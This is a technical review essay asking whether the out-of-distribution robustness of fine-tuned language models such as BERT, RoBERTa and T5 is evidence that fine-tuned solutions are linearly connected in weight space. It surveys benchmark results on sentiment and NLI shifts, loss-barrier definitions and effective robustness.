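# Out-of-distribution generalisation of pretrained language models as evidence for shared structure between fine-tuned solutions

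## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and weight space

If a language model fine-tuned on film reviews from one website also works on reviews from another, does that show it resembles a model fine-tuned on the second website? Fine-tuning is a short second round of training that fits a general-purpose language model to one task, such as telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) that fine-tuned language models often lose little accuracy on text of a new kind. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Qin, Qian and colleagues took this to imply a connection between models trained on different data. By this they meant a path from the numbers inside one model to those inside the other, with every model along the way also working.

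### From base model to fine-tuned solution

A language model is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are on a set of examples.

Pretraining comes first and needs no human labels. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is typical of the models in the early experiments. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, picked out 15% of the word pieces in each passage, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals. The resulting network is the base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on labelled examples of the task, usually updating every weight. This takes much less computation than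 pretraining. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each of their standard classification tasks, and estimated that any of their results could be reproduced from the base model in an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips. The weights at the end of a fine-tuning run are a fine-tuned solution.

BERT represents a passage as a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version), and a classification head converts that list into a label, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The head is a small layer with one row of weights per label, so a two-label task adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights to the 110 million already set by pretraining. The new weights start at random values. Some models, such as T5, need no classification head because they write their answers as text. Qin and colleagues used T5 in most of their experiments.

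A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared BERT models that had the same base, data and settings and differed only in the seed, which determined the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The seed can affect how well a model trains. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the best run. Because models trained on the same data with different seeds already differ somewhat, a difference between models trained on different data means little until one knows how much models differ from the seed alone.

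### Two tasks and four datasets

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. In sentiment classification, the model reads a text and labels it positive or negative. For example, "The plot creaks, but I would happily see it again tomorrow" is positive. In natural language inference (NLI), the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise "Fog kept the ferry in harbour until noon" contradicts the hypothesis "The ferry sailed at dawn".

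Two of the recurring datasets are collections of film reviews. SST-2 contains short judgements by professional critics, and IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The other two are for natural language inference (NLI). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, for which paid writers wrote hypotheses intended to make a trained model answer wrongly.

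### In and out of distribution

Test data are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. The terms depend only on the fine-tuning data, so IMDb reviews are ID for a model fine-tuned on IMDb but OOD for a model fine-tuned on SST-2. A text can therefore be OOD even if the pretraining data included many similar texts. A model's generalisation gap is its ID score minus its OOD score.

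In a natural shift, the genre, topic or source of the text changes, and nobody has chosen the examples to make models fail. Hendrycks and colleagues created such shifts by pairing similar datasets, such as SST-2 and IMDb, or by splitting a single dataset, for instance dividing restaurant reviews by cuisine. They then tested the models without adapting them to the new text. MNLI has a natural shift built in because its training set covers only five of its genres. It has separate test sets for those genres ("matched") and for the unfamiliar ones ("mismatched").

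Natural shifts vary greatly in size, and a small gap may only mean that the shift was mild. Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, a network from before BERT, and it scored 72.3% on matched and 72.1% on mismatched MNLI, so pretraining on BERT's scale isn't needed to explain a gap that small. On SNLI, an older NLI dataset built on image captions, the same network scored 60.7% after training on MNLI, compared with 86.7% after training on SNLI itself.

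Adversarial examples are different because people construct or select them to make a model fail. ANLI consists mostly of such examples. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining data, on SNLI and MNLI. It scored about 91% on MNLI but 31% on ANLI, where guessing would give 33%. The low score reflects how ANLI was collected, since its test sets contain only examples that a model had got wrong. RoBERTa scored 48% on the first round, in which people wrote examples to fool BERT, but 25% and 22% on the second and third, in which they wrote them to fool RoBERTa models. ANLI's premises are also longer than MNLI's and come largely from Wikipedia. Qin and colleagues' comparison of MNLI with ANLI therefore mixes a change of source with a selection for difficulty.

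Recognising that a text is unlike the training data, so that the model can abstain, is a separate skill from classifying the text correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this too, treating low confidence in a prediction as a sign of unfamiliar input. But flagging a cookery column as unfamiliar does not show how well a sentiment model classifies film reviews from a new site, and only its performance on those reviews bears on whether two fine-tuned models are alike.

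### Weight space and the straight line

A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which contains one point for each complete setting of the weights. For the smaller BERT, this space has 110 million dimensions. If the height at each point is the model's loss on a chosen dataset, the heights form a landscape in which good models lie in valleys. The landscape depends on the dataset, so switching from SST-2 to IMDb may raise or lower the loss at points between two models, even though the models' positions stay the same.

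Linear interpolation walks from one model to another in a straight line. For models with weights θ_A and θ_B, the mixture at position α is

(1−α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α running from 0 to 1.

A weight that is 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B becomes 0.7 at α = 0.25. The experimenter mixes every weight by the same rule and tests the resulting model without further training. Qin and colleagues tested 24 mixtures between each pair. A mixture can perform badly even when both original models are good classifiers, because each layer depends on the exact form of what it receives from earlier layers. Averaging the two models' answers, by contrast, usually gives a decent classifier.

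The loss barrier puts a number on the damage. In the form that Juneja and colleagues give, with L for loss, it is

sup over α of L((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) − [(1−α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B)].

The first term is the mixture's loss. The bracket is what the loss would be if it changed linearly from one end of the line to the other, and "sup" takes the largest amount by which the first exceeds the second anywhere on the line. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.30 on some test set, model B has a loss of 0.50, and three mixtures give the values below.

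| α | Loss of the mixture | Weighted average of the two models' losses | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.22, though a finer grid might show a slightly higher peak. A barrier cannot be negative, because the excess is zero at both ends. Two models are linearly connected when the barrier between them is negligible, but researchers differ on what counts as negligible. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used error rates and ignored increases of less than two percentage points.

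Some papers use a second version of the formula, and the choice matters for models trained on different data. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the plain average of the two endpoint losses from the highest loss on the line. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still defines the barrier this way, provided that the two endpoints have about the same loss. Models trained on different data rarely meet that condition on any one test set. If the losses in the table had climbed evenly from 0.30 to 0.50, the weighted formula would give a barrier of zero. The plain average would give 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, but only because model B is worse on this dataset. Many papers plot accuracy instead of loss, which is usually harmless, though Juneja and colleagues found that mixtures with lower loss did not always have higher accuracy.

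### Basins and task vectors

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, observe that researchers often use "basin" loosely, for any area of weight space where the loss is fairly low. In the stricter sense, which they and others have formalised in slightly different ways, a basin is a region in which any mixture of good models is also good. Juneja and colleagues require that, for every set of models in the region, the loss of a mixture exceed the weighted average of the models' own losses by at most a small tolerance ε. This condition is stronger than requiring low loss along the straight lines between pairs. The loss can be low along all three sides of the triangle between three models but high in the middle, so a result about pairs is evidence for a common basin but not proof of one.

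A task vector describes a fine-tuned model by its displacement from the base model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. For two models with the same base, interpolation and task vectors are two descriptions of one operation:

(1−α)θ_A + αθ_B = θ_pre + (1−α)τ_A + ατ_B.

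The halfway mixture is thus the base model plus half of each task vector. A new head has no task vector because it has no pretrained weights to subtract. Ilharco and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that need no new weights for a task, and suggested mixing only the shared weights when a model has a new head.

### Why a straight path is the stronger finding

Low-loss paths between trained networks are common if the paths may bend. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting weights and then searched for paths between them. A path of two straight segments was enough to keep the test error nearly constant. The error reached 90% at the midpoint of the direct line between two copies of one network, which is equivalent to guessing on a task with ten classes.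 Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since found winding low-loss paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images with captions. Qin and colleagues also used a curve to connect fine-tuned language models whose performance dropped sharply along the straight line between them.

Such curves are weak evidence about any particular pair of networks, because the search for a curve succeeds for nearly any pair. It trains the bend on the task, with as many adjustable parameters as the network has weights. A straight line has no adjustable parameters, since the two models determine it completely, and error often rises along it even between fairly closely related networks. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image networks from identical random weights, changing only the order and random alteration of the training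 images. For all but the smallest network, error on the line rose to the level of guessing. The barrier disappeared when the pair also shared the early part of training. Sharing the first 3% was enough for one small network, while a larger one needed 20%.

A barrier between two models does not prove that they compute different things. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. One neuron multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1, each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the results. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that computes the same function, but averaging the two networks' weights makes both multipliers zero, so the output is zero for every x. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes this freedom to reorder neurons as a main reason why separately trained networks look isolated in weight space. However,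 *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that mixtures of sufficiently wide networks match the originals without reordering. Crisostomi notes that models fine-tuned from one base largely avoid the problem, partly because pretraining has already fixed which neuron does what.

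## What Hendrycks and colleagues found, and how well it has held up

The idea that fine-tuned solutions are connected started from test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much accuracy models keep when the test text differs from the training text, and found that BERT and related models usually kept more than older models did. That comparison has held up well, but the broader claim that pretrained models are robust has not held up as well. Later studies found accuracy losses ranging from about one point to more than forty, depending on the task, the new text and the fine-tuning data.

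### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues built their distribution shifts from seven datasets. They paired SST-2 with IMDb, using each in turn as the training set and as the OOD test set, and divided the other five by source or topic. They used Yelp reviews of restaurants from four cuisines, Amazon reviews of five kinds of clothing and two of entertainment, and MNLI text from telephone calls, face-to-face conversations and letters. They split ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension dataset, into news articles from CNN and from the Daily Mail. They divided STS-B, in which a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning, into image captions, video captions, headlines and news reports. They trained each model on one part and tested it on another, without adaptation.

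The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag of words, which counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Six models started from word2vec or GloVe, ready-made tables that give each word a fixed list of numbers. Some averaged these lists, while others fed them into an LSTM, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, or a ConvNet, which combines short runs of neighbouring words. DocQA, a reading-comprehension system, also used GloVe. The other five were pretrained Transformers, in which each word's representation draws directly on the other words in the passage: BERT Base, BERT Large, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a version of BERT with far fewer weights) and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT).

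The table shows selected results, with the ID score before the arrow and the OOD score after it. The first two rows are STS-B scores, which are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The other rows are accuracies in per cent.

| Training text → new text | LSTM with word2vec | ConvNet with GloVe | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 57.8 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
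| Headlines → news paraphrases | 66.2 → −1.9 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 81.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| American → Italian restaurants | 88.0 → 86.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.0 → 91.2 | 93.0 → 91.8 |

The LSTM's score fell by about half when it was tested on captions of videos instead of still images, while RoBERTa's barely changed. Similarly, when the models were trained on IMDb, the LSTM scored only two points below BERT Base on IMDb itself but 24 points below it on SST-2.

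On MNLI, BERT Base fine-tuned on telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa's scores on letters and face-to-face conversations were within half a point of its telephone score of 89.6%. Accuracy therefore changed little with genre, but these results don't establish that pretraining was the reason, because Hendrycks and colleagues reported MNLI scores only for pretrained Transformers, and the older network ESIM had also handled unfamiliar MNLI genres.

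A generalisation gap can mislead when one test set is harder than the other, as in ReCoRD. BERT Base trained on CNN stories scored 53.2 on CNN and 46.7 on the Daily Mail, a gap of 6.5 points. But even BERT Base trained on the Daily Mail did better on CNN (51.8) than on the Daily Mail (48.2), so the Daily Mail questions are harder. The transfer shortfall, which compares the two models on the same Daily Mail questions, was only 1.5 points.

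### Results that cut the other way

BERT Large's correlation with human ratings fell by 24.7 points, from about 88 to 64, when it moved from headlines to paraphrases of sentences in news reports. Both sources are news, so the dataset labels gave no reason to expect such a large fall. BERT Base lost 17.1 points and RoBERTa 15.8. The newer models still ranked above the older ones, which did even worse (the LSTM's ratings had no relation to the human ones), but BERT Large was hardly robust to the change of dataset.

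The ConvNet with GloVe dropped 3.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb, compared with 4.4 for BERT Base. But it scored seven points lower than BERT Base on SST-2, and BERT Base was still well ahead on IMDb. A weak model can have a small gap because its score has little room to fall. In an extreme case, the bag of words fell from 26.8 on headlines to 10.1 on news paraphrases, and this 16.7-point drop was slightly smaller than BERT Base's.

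Nearly every model performed about as well after most changes of cuisine on Yelp. Across all twelve pairings of training and test cuisine, BERT Base never lost more than 2.0 points, and the ConvNet with word2vec never lost more than 2.6. Some of the other older models lost more on certain pairings. GloVe averages lost 9.9 points from American to Chinese restaurants, and from Italian to Chinese the bag of words lost 7.6 and the LSTM with GloVe lost 6.4. These shifts cannot reveal much about pretraining, because an ordinary ConvNet also lost little on them.

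For Amazon reviews, Hendrycks and colleagues reported results only for BERT Base. It predicted star ratings well when the test category was closely related to the training category, such as when it was trained on women's clothing and tested on men's. Its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music. The researchers called this an extreme shift and thought it closer to a domain adaptation problem, in which the model would normally get some training data from the new domain. That distinction is reasonable in practice, but it means that their finding of robustness mostly concerns mild shifts.

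### Size, distillation and pretraining data

Hendrycks and colleagues saw no trend for larger versions of BERT and ALBERT to lose less performance under a distribution shift, although larger networks tend to do so in image recognition. The gap between in-distribution and OOD performance was at least as wide for BERT Large as for BERT Base on both sentiment pairings, and BERT Large scored lower OOD than BERT Base on the two pairings of news sources in STS-B.

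Distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one, sometimes reduced robustness. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points in moving from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT Base lost 6.6. But DistilBERT trained on American restaurants did slightly better on the other three cuisines than on American food. More varied pretraining data seemed to help. RoBERTa generally lost less than BERT Large, and one of the largest differences between them is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text.

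Pretrained models were also better at recognising unfamiliar text. When Hendrycks and colleagues set each model's detection threshold to catch 95% of it, BERT Base also wrongly flagged about 33% of ordinary SST-2 reviews, while the word2vec LSTM wrongly flagged about 92%.

### What the design could not settle

BERT differs from the LSTM in architecture, size and pretraining, and none of the thirteen models was a Transformer trained from scratch, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. The word vectors also came from large amounts of text. GloVe was trained on roughly 840 billion tokens, against about 3 billion for BERT, so the quantity of text alone cannot explain the difference in results.

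Hendrycks and colleagues did not establish why pretrained models were more robust. They rejected the idea that greater accuracy alone explained it, and suggested that diverse data and the pretraining task itself might each play a part. They did not discuss weight space or compare models example by example, so one cannot tell from their tables whether a model trained on SST-2 and a model trained on IMDb make mistakes on the same reviews. They gave one score for each model and pairing, without showing how much it varied between seeds.

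### Effective robustness

If a model does well on new text, it may be unusually robust, or it may just be a better model everywhere. Effective robustness is a way of telling these apart. It measures OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, define it for a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

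acc_in and acc_out are the model's ID and OOD accuracies, and β is the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy usually reach. Researchers estimate β by plotting OOD against ID accuracy for many models and fitting a line. The line fits best if they first convert each accuracy a to log(a/(1−a)), which makes the step from 98% to 99% larger than the step from 70% to 71%. If ordinary models with 90% ID accuracy reach 80% OOD, a model that scores 90% ID and 84% OOD has an effective robustness of four percentage points.

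The 2020 tables allow a rough check of whether BERT's advantage came only from higher ID accuracy. Among models trained on IMDb, the two ConvNets and the GloVe LSTM had ID accuracies between 91.0% and 91.3%, close to BERT Base's 91.8%. On SST-2 they scored between 79.9% and 83.0%, while BERT Base scored 87.6%. Such a small ID advantage can hardly account for a lead of at least 4.6 points. Among models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, the Transformers have higher ID accuracy than any older model, so the line has to be extrapolated. Fitted to the seven older models, it predicts about 86% on IMDb for BERT Base and 90% for RoBERTa, which scored 87.5% and 92.8%. Seven models are too few for much precision, but this supports the view that higher accuracy was not the only reason for BERT's advantage. The line also accounts for the ConvNet's smaller gap, which is about what one would expect from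 a model with 85% accuracy on SST-2.

Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of image classifiers after every pass over the fine-tuning data. Networks that started from random weights never had much of it. Pretrained networks gained it early in fine-tuning, reached a peak and then gradually lost it. By the end, pretrained networks fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had none left on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set of the same kind, but kept some on two other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the learning rate, the loss function and the choice of layers to train. A larger and more varied pretraining set raised the peak, as did harder fine-tuning examples.

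The advantage disappeared because OOD accuracy, though still rising along with ID accuracy, rose more slowly than the line predicts. A fully fine-tuned network can therefore be the most accurate on new images and still be no more robust than its ID accuracy predicts.

This result complicates arguments that infer similarity between models from their robustness. One theoretical explanation of the straight line assumes that different models make similar predictions, but pretrained networks at the peak of their effective robustness correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong. The exceptionally robust networks therefore behaved differently from fully trained ordinary classifiers. Andreassen and colleagues' experiments do not establish how similar two exceptionally robust networks are to each other.

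### Wider and harder tests for text

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to more tasks. It took eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of tests of language understanding, and added fifteen OOD test sets. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models on the original training data. All of them lost accuracy on the OOD test sets, and the average OOD score was about 20% lower than the average ID score in relative terms. ELECTRA-large, a pretrained Transformer of about the same size as BERT Large, did best, averaging 89.2 ID and 74.6 OOD. BERT Base averaged 82.1 ID and 64.1 OOD. People who had seen only a few examples from the original datasets averaged 80.1 on the OOD test sets, though three of the eight human scores were provisional.

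The averages combine very different results across tasks. Models fine-tuned on SST-2 did very well on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart, where ELECTRA-large averaged 94.7%, against 92.4% for people. On judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the same model's OOD score was 37.9 on a correlation scale, against 59.0 for people. Four of the seven datasets in the 2020 study were for sentiment analysis, the task most favourable to the claim that pretrained models are robust.

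Yang and colleagues found that larger models did slightly better, which qualifies the earlier result. The relative loss fell from 18.6% for the smallest T5 to 17.0% for the largest of the three they tested, and from 21.9% for BERT Base to 21.0% for BERT Large. Differences between model families were often as large as differences within them. DistilBERT again lost a little more than BERT Base.

They also asked people to mark the words in a review that justified its label, and compared these with the words that most affected each model's output. RoBERTa-large had the third-best average OOD score, but on sentiment its words overlapped least with the human choices. A model can evidently be accurate on new text without relying on the words that people think matter.

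Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier shifts had been too easy. They measured the similarity in meaning between seven sentiment datasets, and the pairing of SST-2's parent dataset with IMDb came out as the third most similar of 21. They then fine-tuned the large version of T5 on Amazon reviews with three labels (positive, negative and neutral) and tested it on all seven:

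| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews (ID) | 90.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.3% |
| SST film reviews | 75.2% |
| SemEval tweets | 49.9% |
| DynaSent, partly adversarial sentences | 47.4% |

The model scored 95.6% on the remaining dataset, DSC, which consists of product reviews. A single fine-tuned solution thus looks perfectly robust or badly brittle depending on the test. The comparison is somewhat uneven because IMDb and DSC contain no neutral texts. More importantly, Yuan and colleagues chose the shifts for their benchmark partly because scores fell most on them. Their results therefore show that severe failures are easy to find, but give little indication of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

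In NLI the same version of T5 scored 89.4% on MNLI and 36.2% on ANLI, not much better than guessing. A version with three billion weights reached 46.0% on ANLI. Little of the skill that a model learns from MNLI may therefore carry over to ANLI, which matters for Qin and colleagues' comparison of the two datasets in weight space.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how OOD performance changes as ID performance improves. They varied model size, training length, the number of examples and the number of weights they allowed to change. For sentiment, OOD scores rose linearly with ID scores but more slowly, so better models had larger gaps. In question answering, OOD scores hardly moved at first and then climbed quickly. When models trained on MNLI were tested on ANLI, OOD scores fell before they rose, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to models first learning shortcuts such as counting the words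 that two sentences share. On toxic comments that a program had altered to fool classifiers, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. No single line like Andreassen and colleagues' β fits all of these cases.

### Robustness lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may cause some OOD failures, because it can damage useful features that the base model already had. Linear probing avoids this damage by freezing the base model and training only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts in image recognition. Fine-tuning had higher average ID accuracy (85% against 83%) but lower average OOD accuracy (59% against 66%).

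Their explanation works even in a tiny model. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced the feature x₁ + x₂, which is correct apart from its scale, and the head initially multiplies it by 1. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is zero.

Linear probing can change only the head, so it raises the multiplier to 2, which makes the model correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning changes the head and the feature at the same time. With small steps, the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁ both grow from 1 to √2, about 1.41, where their product is 2 and the training error is zero. The feature's weight on x₂ gets no update because x₂ was always zero in the fine-tuning data. The resulting model computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is exact on the fine-tuning data but 29% too low on any input where only x₂ is present.

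In a real network, this happens along many directions at once. Fine-tuning changes the features more for inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data than for others, while the head adjusts to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues found that training the head first and then fine-tuning everything largely avoided the problem. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average out-of-distribution accuracy by 10 points and in-distribution accuracy by one. They expected fine-tuning to do worse than probing only when the pretrained features were good and the distribution shift was large.

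The finding does not fully carry over to text. When Yang and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on MNLI, linear probing did worse than fine-tuning both ID and OOD, and training the head before fine-tuning helped only slightly. They suggested that language tasks are too complex for the frozen features. BERT-type models may need more changes than good image networks do before they can perform a task.

Large language models can often do a task from instructions and a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so researchers can compare a model's performance on new text before and after fine-tuning. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuning them on 10,000 examples from SNLI. They averaged each fine-tuning result over five seeds and tested the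 models on two groups of NLI datasets, an easier one that includes MNLI and a harder one that includes ANLI. For comparison, the same table includes older models fine-tuned on all of SNLI, about 550,000 examples.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | Easier OOD sets | Harder OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
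| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 81.4 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 76.9 | 42.6 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 79.5 | 48.4 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points, but lowered it on the harder datasets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. The drop for GPT-4o-mini may be exaggerated, because Stacey and colleagues counted a dataset as hard if that model scored below 70% after fine-tuning. They did not use Gemini's scores to choose the datasets, and its accuracy fell further. On the easier datasets, accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other.

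This kind of loss is stronger evidence against similarity than an ordinary generalisation gap, which may arise because the new test is harder. Here the test is the same before and after training on SNLI, and the model does worse after. Fine-tuning replaced behaviour that had worked, at least on the harder sets.

The length of training matters too. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (June 2026) describes fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The ID accuracy of the version with four billion weights rose from about 78% to 91% between the first and sixteenth passes over the data, but its OOD accuracy peaked at around the fourth pass and then drifted down. This resembles what Andreassen and colleagues saw in vision, except that here OOD accuracy itself fell. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the standard BERT recipe of only a few passes, and their models might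 have looked less robust after longer training.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this drawback. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) disputes the common view that training on worked answers makes a model memorise while reinforcement learning makes it generalise. According to the paper, earlier studies supporting this view often trained models too briefly, used answers of uneven quality or started from weak base models.

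Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, controlled their data more tightly. They invented languages from artificial grammars, so that the languages could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, and gave 18 open models the same strings either as fine-tuning data or as examples in the prompt. They then tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than slightly faulty ones. Fine-tuning was better on strings from the training language. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the language was close to the training language. On MNLI, fine-tuning generalised better than in-context learning.

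These results are compatible with the performance losses that Stacey and colleagues found. The base model has no existing skill in a made-up grammar for fine-tuning to damage, whereas GPT-4o-mini and Gemini could already do NLI quite well. How much fine-tuning hurts performance probably depends on how well the base model can already do the task.

### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) still cites the 2020 result for the claim that large-scale pretraining has generally improved OOD robustness over earlier architectures, and adds that modern language models remain vulnerable to many distribution shifts in practice. Recent scores support both claims.

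In Stacey and colleagues' results, RoBERTa-large and the fine-tuned Gemini both score 92.6% on SNLI, but Gemini is 23 points ahead on the harder sets, with less than 2% of the training examples. On the third and hardest round of ANLI, Gemini scores 61.5% and RoBERTa-large 28.3%. Almost all of the progress is on hard or adversarial material. When the shift is from SNLI to the familiar genres of MNLI, RoBERTa-large already scores 85.8%, compared with 86.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 88.3% for Gemini. Neither of these newer models is near the frontier any more. Stacey and colleagues note that the newer models are larger and had much more pretraining, and that some of the test sets may have been in their pretraining data.

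Out-of-distribution losses vary more from task to task in smaller models. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, used ordinary distillation to train a 71-million-weight version of DeBERTa, another successor to BERT. It lost 1.3 points from SST-2 (92.7%) to Yelp (91.4%) and 3.8 from MNLI to SNLI. In question answering it lost 42 points, scoring 70.6 on SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia passages, and 28.2 on Natural Questions. Its score was close to chance on HANS, which tests for one kind of shortcut in NLI.

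Kannangara and Dutta repeated the experiment with a Qwen2.5 model that has about 500 million weights. It scored 93.5% on SST-2, with hardly any variation between seeds, but on CR, a set of customer reviews, it averaged 74.6% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Two runs that are indistinguishable on the data they trained for can therefore perform very differently on new text, and the single scores in the 2020 tables could hide such differences. They also observed that small models fall further behind the larger ones they imitate when the text is OOD, which agrees with the warning about DistilBERT.

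Changing the fine-tuning data can reverse much of the drop in performance, but it can also lower performance on another dataset. When Kannangara and Dutta added paraphrases of the training examples, the small DeBERTa model's score rose from 28.2 to 51.9 on Natural Questions but fell from 70.6 to 51.5 on SQuAD. The base model and the task were the same in both cases, so pretraining alone did not determine how robust the fine-tuned model was.

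Other recent work finds large losses on less traditional tasks. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports that a plain fine-tuned RoBERTa matches or beats specialised detectors of machine-written text when tested on the benchmark it was trained on, but does far worse on others. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights to detect false statements, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The models improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and on records of AI agents at work. As with Gemini, this comparison is with the same models before fine-tuning.

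It has also become harder to say what is OOD. Developers of large models seldom disclose all their pretraining data, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) points out that there is no agreed model of the distribution of natural language against which to measure a shift. Scores also depend on the original benchmark. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), adding emoji and other noise to the test sets lowered RoBERTa-large's score from 93.1% to 82.1% on SNLI, but only from 90.6% to 88.0% on MNLI. SNLI's sentences are short image captions, in which a single emoji may replace the word that decides the answer. Talman (2026) removed nouns from NLI examples and concluded in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* that this kind of robustness comes from shortcuts in familiar datasets and is more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

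## From robustness to shared structure: the argument and its premises

Qin and colleagues make the inference from robustness to connection in half a sentence. After citing Hendrycks and colleagues for the finding that pretrained models generalise well to OOD data, they describe this as "implying the connection of minima trained with different data distributions". Their "minima" are fine-tuned solutions, points at which training has made the loss low. The remark explains why they ran the experiment introduced in the next sentence. They offer no argument for the implication, and hardly needed one, since they could test for a connection directly. The inference still matters because OOD scores are easy to obtain, even for models whose developers keep the weights secret. If it were sound, researchers could use the scores to learn how models are related internally without needing the weights.

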